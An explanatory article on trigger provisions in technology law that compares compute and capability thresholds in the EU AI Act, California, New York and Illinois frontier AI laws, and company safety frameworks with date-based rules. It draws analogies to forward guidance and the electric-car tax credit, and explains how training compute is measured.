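# Capability-triggered provisions in technology law: rules that start at a measured threshold instead of on a date

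## What a trigger provision is and what it consists of

A trigger provision is a rule in a law or company policy that takes effect, tightens or ends when a measured quantity crosses a stated value. A date provision takes effect or ends on a calendar date, and one that ends on a date is called a sunset. Most statutes start on a date. Drafters use a trigger when a rule should apply only once a technology, firm or danger reaches a certain size, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The US Supreme Court upheld an early example in 1813, a law that took effect only after a finding of fact. Triggers became prominent in AI policy in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. The European Union and several US states have since passed similar laws, and the leading AI companies have tied safeguards to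 the results of tests on their own models.

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, contains one duty that starts on a date and another that can start at a trigger. Subsection (a) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The framework is a document in which a developer of very large AI models explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Subsection (d) also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A developer qualifies once it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. No one can yet know when, or whether,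 the audit duty will start for a company that is small today. If the company first qualifies on 1 June 2029, for example, the duty begins on 30 August 2029.

Few provisions depend on a date alone or a threshold alone. Subsection (a) starts on a fixed date, but it too applies only to developers above the two thresholds. The company in the example would therefore need a framework on the day it qualified, without the 90-day grace period.

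### The parts

A complete trigger provision has six parts: a measure, a threshold, a measurer, a consequence, a backstop date and an updating rule. The EU's AI Act has five of them. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, the measure is the cumulative computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the threshold is 10^25. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities". The consequence is that the model is classified as one "with systemic risk", which obliges its developer to assess and mitigate that risk.

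Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer and the Commission share the measurer's role. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission then decides, and it can also designate a model that nobody has reported. Crossing 10^25 therefore creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut, whereas the US state laws use the number as the definition itself and allow no such rebuttal.

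The updating rule requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (its own secondary legislation) when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made the old value obsolete. California's rule is weaker. According to a California legislative committee analysis, an earlier version of the state's frontier AI bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, so the threshold changes only if they pass a new law.

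The compute rule in the AI Act has no backstop date, meaning a date on which a rule takes effect even if its trigger has not been met. The Commission proposed one for a different part of the Act in November 2025, when it suggested that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that score creditworthiness, should start only after the technical standards for complying with them were available. Leaseurope, the trade association of the European leasing industry, reported a final backstop of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the trigger was a Commission decision confirming that adequate support for compliance existed, which is a looser test than a numerical threshold. The law as adopted in 2026 has fixed dates instead. The law firm Cooley lists the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027,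 the same date as the proposed backstop.

### Three jobs for a threshold

A threshold can determine who is covered, when a duty begins, or when a rule ends. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses thresholds mainly for coverage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer" with a few duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. The 90-day clause in Illinois determines when a duty begins. One threshold often determines both coverage and timing. In Europe, for example, crossing 10^25 operations brings a developer under the rules and starts the two-week deadline.

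Thresholds that end a rule are less common. A drafter who wants a duty to lapse when a danger passes needs a measure that can fall. Revenue can fall, and the state laws count only the preceding calendar year's, so a developer whose revenue drops below $500 million leaves the upper tier the next year. In Europe, the developer of a model that the Commission has designated may request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission may lift the designation. Training compute cannot fall for a given model, because operations already performed still count and the state laws add any later fine-tuning to the total.

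### Measures, proxies and two kinds of error

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified, usually dangerous, task, such as guiding a novice through the production of a weapon. An incident count is the number of harmful events or near misses. No current frontier law uses such a count as a trigger. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report each critical safety incident individually, and the number of earlier reports doesn't change a report's legal effect. Company size, usually measured by annual revenue, indicates who can afford to comply. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

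Most of these measures are proxies for something that officials cannot observe directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with nested proxies easily drift from their purpose. This drift can cause a trigger to fire when the danger is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is present (a missed alarm).

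In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that the 10^26 threshold produces both false alarms and missed alarms. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado expects many of their developers to face audits and reporting duties for models that pose no threat. A developer can also stay below the threshold by distilling a large model, which means training a smaller one to reproduce much of its behaviour. Her argument about missed alarms is the stronger one, because the rising count shows that the threshold no longer singles out a few leading models but doesn't show that any of the models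 above it are harmless.

Drafters can choose whether to risk covering too much or too little. The EU has a rebuttal procedure to correct false alarms, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses; the state laws have neither. When a trigger combines two measures, the choice between "and" and "or" also affects which error is more likely. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or was expected to perform about as well as a 2024 model of that size. The "or" meant that the bill would have covered capable models that needed little compute. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train, so large models would have dropped out of coverage as computation became cheaper.

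### If-then commitments

In AI policy, a capability trigger is called an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment or development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this type by the time of the primer.

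Its main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky calls this the tripwire capability. A developer whose model has it should deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and should store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

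The argument for this format is that people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still sign the same commitment. Those who expect it soon expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. This agreement depends on tests that detect the capability, and Karnofsky describes how they can miss it or falsely indicate it. A model may fail a test and then succeed with a different prompt, further training or better tools. It may also pass because it memorised similar problems. To reduce missed alarms, Karnofsky proposes a buffer that makes the safeguards due when tests suggest the capability is near, although this causes more false alarms.

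Such thresholds have already been triggered. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology under its own framework.

### AI thresholds in force

The state laws now combine the two approaches. They use compute and revenue to select companies, then require those companies to define their own capability thresholds and make the resulting promises enforceable. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

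Only California's law, of the three state frontier laws, is already in effect. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The EU's duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

| Rule | Measure and threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
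|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable) | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risk | In force and enforceable |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
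| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit above $500 million revenue | Most duties start 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability evaluations against AI Safety Levels | Stricter safeguards at each level | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Stricter safeguards at each level | Company policy |
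| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Five Critical Capability Levels | Security tiers for each level | Company policy |

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Connecticut has adopted the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million, in a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Four states now use the compute figure, so if it is a poor threshold, all four share the flaw.

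### Why US courts allow laws that wait on a finding

Lawyers use the term "contingent legislation" for a law that starts when an official finds a certain fact. The US Constitution gives the power to legislate to Congress, and litigants have argued that such laws hand some of that power to the executive by leaving it part of the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a law of this kind in *Cargo of Brig Aurora v. U. States* (1813), a case about goods that the government claimed under the non-intercourse acts of 1809 and 1810. vLex's *Delegation of Power* summarises the holding as allowing Congress to declare an embargo and make its application depend on a factual finding by the President.

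In Field v. Clark (1892), a harder case, the Court upheld a tariff law that let the President suspend favourable terms for countries whose duties he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* compares this to speeding laws, where the legislature sets the limit and the police find whether a driver has exceeded it. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Field v. Clark*, Justice Lamar objected that the 1813 law depended on a clear, objective event, whereas the tariff law let the President make policy. For AI, "more than 10^26 operations" resembles a speed limit, while "capabilities that pose an unreasonable danger" calls for a judgment like the President's about tariffs.

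Lamar's view did not prevail. In J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), the Court accepted that Congress may leave judgment to the executive if it lays down an "intelligible principle" (quoted in Ballotpedia) for the official to follow. Few statutes have failed this test. The best-known failure is the National Industrial Recovery Act, which the Court struck down in part in 1935. One of its sections, at issue in Panama Refining v. Ryan, let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas but did not state when he should do so, so in effect it had a consequence but no trigger. Coglianese (2019) argues that the Court has been consistent ever since, because the doctrine forbids only the transfer of full, expansive lawmaking power. On that reading, a clause that confines an agency to one measure and one consequence is safe.

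*Legal Considerations* sets out other limits on an agency that makes the finding. The agency's definition generally cannot override one in the statute. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, since the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference, and under the major questions doctrine they expect clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. These limits pose little risk to an agency that only checks whether a model exceeds a number in the statute, but an agency that picks the measure itself, or moves the number far from where Congress put it, needs explicit permission in the statute.

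## Choosing between a date, a trigger and a combination

With a fixed date, everyone affected by a rule knows when to be ready, and nobody has to measure anything for the rule to start. But the drafter has to forecast when the rule will become necessary. A trigger needs no such forecast, but someone must be able to observe the event soon after it happens, with little room for dispute. Dates therefore suit things people can predict, such as how long firms need to prepare, while triggers suit events people can detect but not predict. The main reason to consider combining the two is that forecasts of when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive vary widely, and tests can fail to detect those capabilities.

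### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028, 2030 or 2034, and the ideal rule would begin on the day it arrives.

A rule set to start in 2030 is two years late if the capability arrives in 2028, on time if it arrives in 2030, and four years early if it arrives in 2034. Across the three cases, the average delay is 0.67 years and the average early start is 1.33 years.

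Suppose that a test detects the capability six months after it arrives, but fails one time in five. When the test works, the rule starts half a year late whatever the arrival date, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 years to the average delay. When it fails, the rule doesn't start until somebody notices and lawmakers step in. If that takes D years from the arrival, the average delay is 0.4 + 0.2D years. The trigger then starts the rule later on average than a fixed date would, unless D is less than 16 months. If D is ten years, the average delay is 2.4 years. The trigger never starts the rule early in this example, which leaves out false alarms.

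With a backstop date of 2032, if the test fails to detect the capability, the rule starts four years late for a capability that arrived in 2028 and two years late for one that arrived in 2030. If the capability arrives in 2034, the rule starts two years early whether or not the test works.

| Rule | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2034 | Average years late | Average years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
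| Date: 2030 | 2 late | On time | 4 early | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Trigger alone | 0.5 late; D late if the test fails | 0.5 late; D late if the test fails | 0.5 late; D late if the test fails | 0.4 + 0.2D | 0 |
| Trigger, 2032 backstop | 0.5 late; 4 late if the test fails | 0.5 late; 2 late if the test fails | 2 early | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trigger, 2030 backstop | 0.5 late; 2 late if the test fails | On time | 4 early | 0.27 | 1.33 |

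The trigger with a 2032 backstop has the same average lateness as the dated rule and half the average earliness. But it has a one in fifteen chance of starting four years late, whereas the dated rule is never more than two years late. If harm grows with the square of the delay, lateness does slightly more harm under the combination than under the dated rule (1.47 against 1.33).

The last row keeps the 2030 date and adds a trigger that can make the rule start earlier but not later. Leaving aside false alarms and the cost of testing, this can't be worse than the date alone, and here it cuts the average delay by more than half. It is also better than the 2032 backstop if a year of delay is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a year of unnecessary regulation.

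This comparison depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the possible years were 2029, 2030 and 2031, the dated rule would average only four months late and four months early, and a test that fails one time in five would hardly be worth running.

### Interest rates: from dates to unemployment figures

Central banks have used both a date and a trigger for the same decision. After the 2008 financial crisis they cut interest rates almost to zero and then tried to persuade borrowers and investors that rates would stay low, a practice called forward guidance. The US Federal Reserve at first used vague wording, such as a promise in June 2011 to keep rates low for an "extended period", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*. In August 2011 it switched to dates, announcing that it expected no change until at least mid-2013, and it later extended the date to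 late 2014 and then to mid-2015.

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with a condition. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, said that the old date and the new threshold both implied a first rise in 2015, so the switch changed what would happen if the forecast proved wrong but not the expected timing. Investors could now revise their own expectations whenever new unemployment figures came out, instead of waiting for the Fed to announce a new date each time the outlook changed.

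The UK's central bank made a similar promise in August 2013. In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), its rate-setting committee undertook not to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Three "knockouts" could end the promise early:

- the committee thought inflation more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months' time;
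- the public's expectations of inflation drifted from the 2% target;
- the Bank's financial stability committee found that low rates posed a serious threat which regulators could not contain by other means.

The same document explains why the committee rejected a date. Dates are simple to understand, but they don't show people how the Bank would respond to a surprise, and if the Bank moves a date, people may conclude that it has broken its word. The committee conceded that a condition is harder for the public to use, since people need to know the current figure and roughly where it is heading. It chose unemployment because the figure is fairly stable, statisticians seldom revise it much, and most people know what it means. The "output gap", the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce, was closer to what the committee cared about, but nobody can observe it directly.

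Unemployment was then 7.8%. In a letter published by the Bank of England, its Governor, Mark Carney, put the chance of unemployment reaching 7% by the third quarter of 2016 at about even. In November the Bank brought the expected date forward by 18 months, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. Outside forecasts were also too late. After that revision, the economist Costas Milas argued that the fall might still take until the second quarter of 2016. Forecasters surveyed by Reuters expected it in February 2015, according to the Bank's January minutes (Bank of England, 2014). By mid-February 2014 unemployment was 0.1 percentage points above the threshold, and the Bank expected it to reach 7% within the quarter, about two and a half years ahead of the Bank's original central forecast.

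Carney then replaced the guidance, six months after launching it. According to The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules*, the Governor said that rates could stay where they were because the economy still had slack to use up. Reaching the threshold was a false alarm because unemployment, though accurately measured, was a poor proxy for spare capacity. It had fallen to the chosen level before spare capacity had become scarce.

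The false alarm did little damage because the Bank had refused to make a rate rise automatic. The Bank uses "threshold" for a point at which the committee reconsiders and "trigger" for one at which it must act. It ruled out triggers, arguing that no single indicator summarises an economy. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Bernanke described the Fed's 6.5% in the same way, as a point at which it would consider a rise. Banking regulators do attach automatic consequences to some figures, such as a bank's capital. The drawback of discretion is that the threshold gives less information about when the committee will act. The forecasters in the Reuters survey brought forward the date at which they expected 7% unemployment, but not the date at which they expected the first rate rise.

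### The EU's high-risk rules: from a trigger back to dates

European legislators went the other way. The AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI for uses the Act lists, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. By late 2025, the technical standards explaining how to comply were clearly going to be late, and the national authorities that would supervise companies were also behind schedule.

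The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) therefore tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision that adequate support existed. For listed uses, the duties would begin six months after that decision or on 2 December 2027, whichever came first. For products, the delay would be twelve months and the backstop date 2 August 2028. A decision on listed uses would therefore have started the duties before the backstop date only if the Commission made it before 2 June 2027.

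A company could not easily have predicted when the Commission would decide that there was enough support. Standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines could all count as support, so the Commission would have been judging partly its own progress.

Business groups disagreed about how to set the start date. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC and several campaign groups objected to the delay itself.

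The Council, which represents the member states, backed fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to its announcement of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), turned the two backstops into the start dates. Its preamble attributes the postponement to standards and authorities not being ready on time. It asks the Commission to have support ready "in due time" but does not make this a condition for the duties to start. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators amend the law a second time.

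Both versions had the same latest possible start. The legislators removed the chance of an earlier one, which the law firm Pinsent Masons notes the Commission's plan would have allowed. Companies gained the assurance that nothing would begin before December 2027, though this gain was modest because the Commission's plan already guaranteed them at least six months' notice. The people whom the rules protect lost any earlier protection they might have had if the standards had been ready quickly.

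A date also provides certainty only if the legislature is willing to keep it. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties were due to begin. Until that month, careful companies had to prepare for a deadline they expected lawmakers to cancel.

The new dates give developers a reason to launch early. If a developer lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the applicable cut-off date, the regulation lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

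### Electric cars: a count that the seller can influence

The US Congress used a sales count to phase out a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars. The credit began to shrink for each manufacturer after it had sold 200,000 qualifying cars in the United States. According to Fortune's *Tesla Buyers Hear Clock Ticking as $7,500 Credit Phases Out* (2018), the idea was that support should decline once manufacturers were producing at scale and had reduced their costs. Sales served as a proxy for falling costs, and because each company had its own count, the most successful seller lost the credit first.

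Under the rule in the IRS's *Phase-out of Credit for New Qualified Plug-in Electric Drive Motor Vehicles* (2018), the credit halved at the start of the second calendar quarter after the one in which the manufacturer sold its 200,000th car. It halved again two quarters later and ended two quarters after that. A few days' difference in sales could therefore move the first reduction by three months. If Tesla had sold its 200,000th car on 30 June 2018, its customers would have had the full credit until the end of September. It reached that number in July, so they had it until the end of December.

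The later crossing also delayed each subsequent cut by a quarter. A buyer received $3,750 more in the last quarter of 2018 than they otherwise would have, and $1,875 more in the second and fourth quarters of 2019. With steady sales, the total is $7,500 for every car sold in one quarter. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Passed 200,000 US Electric Car Deliveries In July* (2018) estimated that 35,000 to 50,000 additional buyers would get the full credit. At 50,000 cars a quarter, the whole delay was worth $375 million, close to the more than $400 million that Safehaven attributes to Bloomberg.

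The analyst Gene Munster suggested that Tesla might have delayed the crossing to "game the tax credit". Tesla's deliveries to Canada rose in the second quarter, and about 11,000 Model 3s were in transit at the end of June, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Won't Say If It Passed The Federal $7,500 EV Tax Credit*. Elon Musk denied any intentional slowdown, but told an interviewer that Tesla had not paid for faster shipping to get cars delivered by the end of the quarter. One crossing isn't enough to show whether the delay was deliberate, since a company expanding production quickly could have had as many cars in transit for ordinary reasons. But Tesla controlled the deliveries, and its customers stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars if it waited a few days.

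Companies would have adjusted their timing to a calendar date too. Congress later dropped the 200,000 limit, and in 2025 it repealed the credit with a fixed end date. S&P Global reported that Tesla then focused on delivering as many cars as possible before the deadline and put off its cheaper models until afterwards. But Tesla could not move that deadline, whereas under the 200,000 limit its own deliveries had determined when the deadline fell.

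### Wait for evidence, or act at once

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about whether to make rules conditional. Critics of if-then commitments argue that such commitments can postpone action indefinitely. Until a test finds the dangerous capability, a developer has to do little beyond testing, and anyone who dislikes the result can ask for better evidence. They prefer measures that take effect immediately, such as liability for harm caused by AI, licences for developers, taxes on chips or a moratorium on new data centres. They also think the years safety researchers spent designing tests would have been better spent persuading legislators to slow development.

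The AI newsletter Transformer, which favours if-then rules, accepts part of the criticism. Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, it warned that some calls for "evidence-based" policy might be attempts to prevent any regulation. It also warned that legislators who began work only when a model crossed a tripwire might need another 24 months and finish too late. A trigger therefore saves time only if lawmakers have already written the rule it brings into force. In the worked example, waiting to write the rule would add two years to the six months needed for detection. The rule would then start two and a half years late even when the test worked, which is worse than the dated rule's worst case.

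Defenders of conditional rules reply that early rules may be wrong or too costly. Transformer argued in 2024 that it was premature to put particular capability thresholds into law, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. It proposed instead that the law require companies to write their own commitments and keep them. Some defenders make a stronger claim about timing. They argue that a general pause in 2023 would have kept researchers from learning much of what they have since learned about making AI safe, while preventing almost no catastrophic risk, because the models of the time were too weak. They add that legislators have been more willing to require safety frameworks, as in California's SB 53, than to slow development directly. The critics can answer that SB 53 supports their side, since companies above its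 thresholds have had duties from the day it took effect, whether or not any test has found a danger.

The two sides differ most over which mistake is worse. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon, and doubt that tests will catch them, have reason to accept years of unnecessary regulation, while those who expect them late, or think that today's safeguards will prove useless, have reason to wait. A backstop date meets the objection that a trigger could postpone a rule indefinitely, but it can cause the premature regulation that defenders of conditional rules want to avoid. In the example, the 2032 backstop imposes the rule two years early in one case out of three.

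Those two years matter more for some duties than for others. Publishing a safety framework two years too soon costs a large developer little, but halting a model's training that early could cost it billions of dollars. Lawmakers can therefore start the cheap duties on a date and tie the expensive ones to a trigger, correcting the threshold later if it proves wrong. The cheap duties can include the testing that the trigger depends on.

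## Training compute as the measure

To check whether a frontier AI law covers its model, a developer can calculate the training compute by counting the operations training requires or by recording how long its chips ran.

### Two ways to count

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes part in about four more when the software works out the adjustment. The total is therefore roughly:

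training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. It suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them the formula should use that smaller number instead of the total.

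The guidelines also describe a method based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice.

Meta has published the inputs to both methods for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For the second, Meta reported 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which is 1.11 × 10^11 seconds. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision Meta used, and Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the result is 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

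The hardware figure is 16% higher, perhaps because the reported hours include chip time outside the main training run. Both methods put Llama's training compute at about four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than half the states' threshold of 10^26. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while the state laws don't cover it. To cross 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

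Anyone who checks such a figure needs an accurate estimate of utilisation. If an auditor assumed that Meta's chips ran at peak speed throughout, the hardware method would give 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and Llama would appear to cross the American threshold. The auditor also needs to know the numerical precision, because chips perform low-precision operations faster but the Commission counts all operations equally. The same number of chip-hours can therefore yield very different totals.

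Training compute is also different from a model's size, because it depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

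Developers may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions. The margin allows for estimates that developers make before training ends, but it makes the threshold less exact. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold of 10^25, may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have met the guidelines' accuracy requirement.

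### What counts in law

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used in the final run of pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. The laws count more than that, though they differ on the details.

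In the EU, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. This includes compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and for generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. The exception is publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

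The Commission also excludes compute used for safety tests, which do not improve the model. Counting it would also have given developers a reason to test less. Developers do not have to count research that helps only because people learn from it, such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training technique. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score another model's answers so that the other model can learn from the scores.

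The most important exclusion is for distillation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model's total includes the compute for any private training text the larger one generates, but not the 8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger one. The smaller model can therefore stay below the EU threshold. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute. The article also reports that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

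California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the software rewards successful attempts. Illinois also counts the original run and material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's first version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models. Governor Hochul signed amendments to the act in March 2026. According to the Center for Data Innovation, they replaced that language with California's.

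| Use of compute | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data is public | Not listed |
| Training a larger model for distillation | Excluded | Not listed |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Not listed |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Excluded | Not listed |
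| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not listed |

The state definitions give examples of what the compute total includes, so compute they don't mention may still count. A regulator could argue, for instance, that compute used to generate synthetic data for a model was used to train it. The states have no list of exclusions like the Commission's for a developer close to 10^26 to rely on.

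Lawmakers also have to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. In the EU, a company becomes responsible if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

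None of these laws counts inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that this is a serious gap, because a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute on each answer. Adding all inference to the total would be a poor solution, because the total would rise with use and a popular model would eventually cross any threshold without becoming more capable. An inference threshold would have to be based on the compute used per task, which users can change after release.

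### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that compute was the best measure then available for deciding which models regulators should look at. One of its main advantages is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, because by then the developer has to have chosen the model's size, gathered the data and reserved the chips. Regulators can then learn about a powerful model while its developer is still building it. No one can evaluate a model's capabilities until there is a model to test, or count its users until people start using it.

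Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm this without revealing the model or its training data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without a separate test of their size. Heim and Koessler also considered the measure hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute usually gets a less capable model.

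This case rests on scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Those predictions improve smoothly as compute increases, but practical abilities improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no partial credit. Even so, a regulator concerned about one dangerous task can't use a scaling law to work out how much compute a model will need to perform it.

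Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. They noted that later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. Developers also repeat those stages many times, which makes the total tedious to update. Yet they acknowledged that these small additions could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The additions are no longer small. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The EU and the states were right to count later stages as well as pretraining.

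### How well compute tracks capability

Counting the compute used for reasoning training does not fully solve the problem, because that compute can improve a model far more than the same amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, with o1 set to reason at length. GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference.

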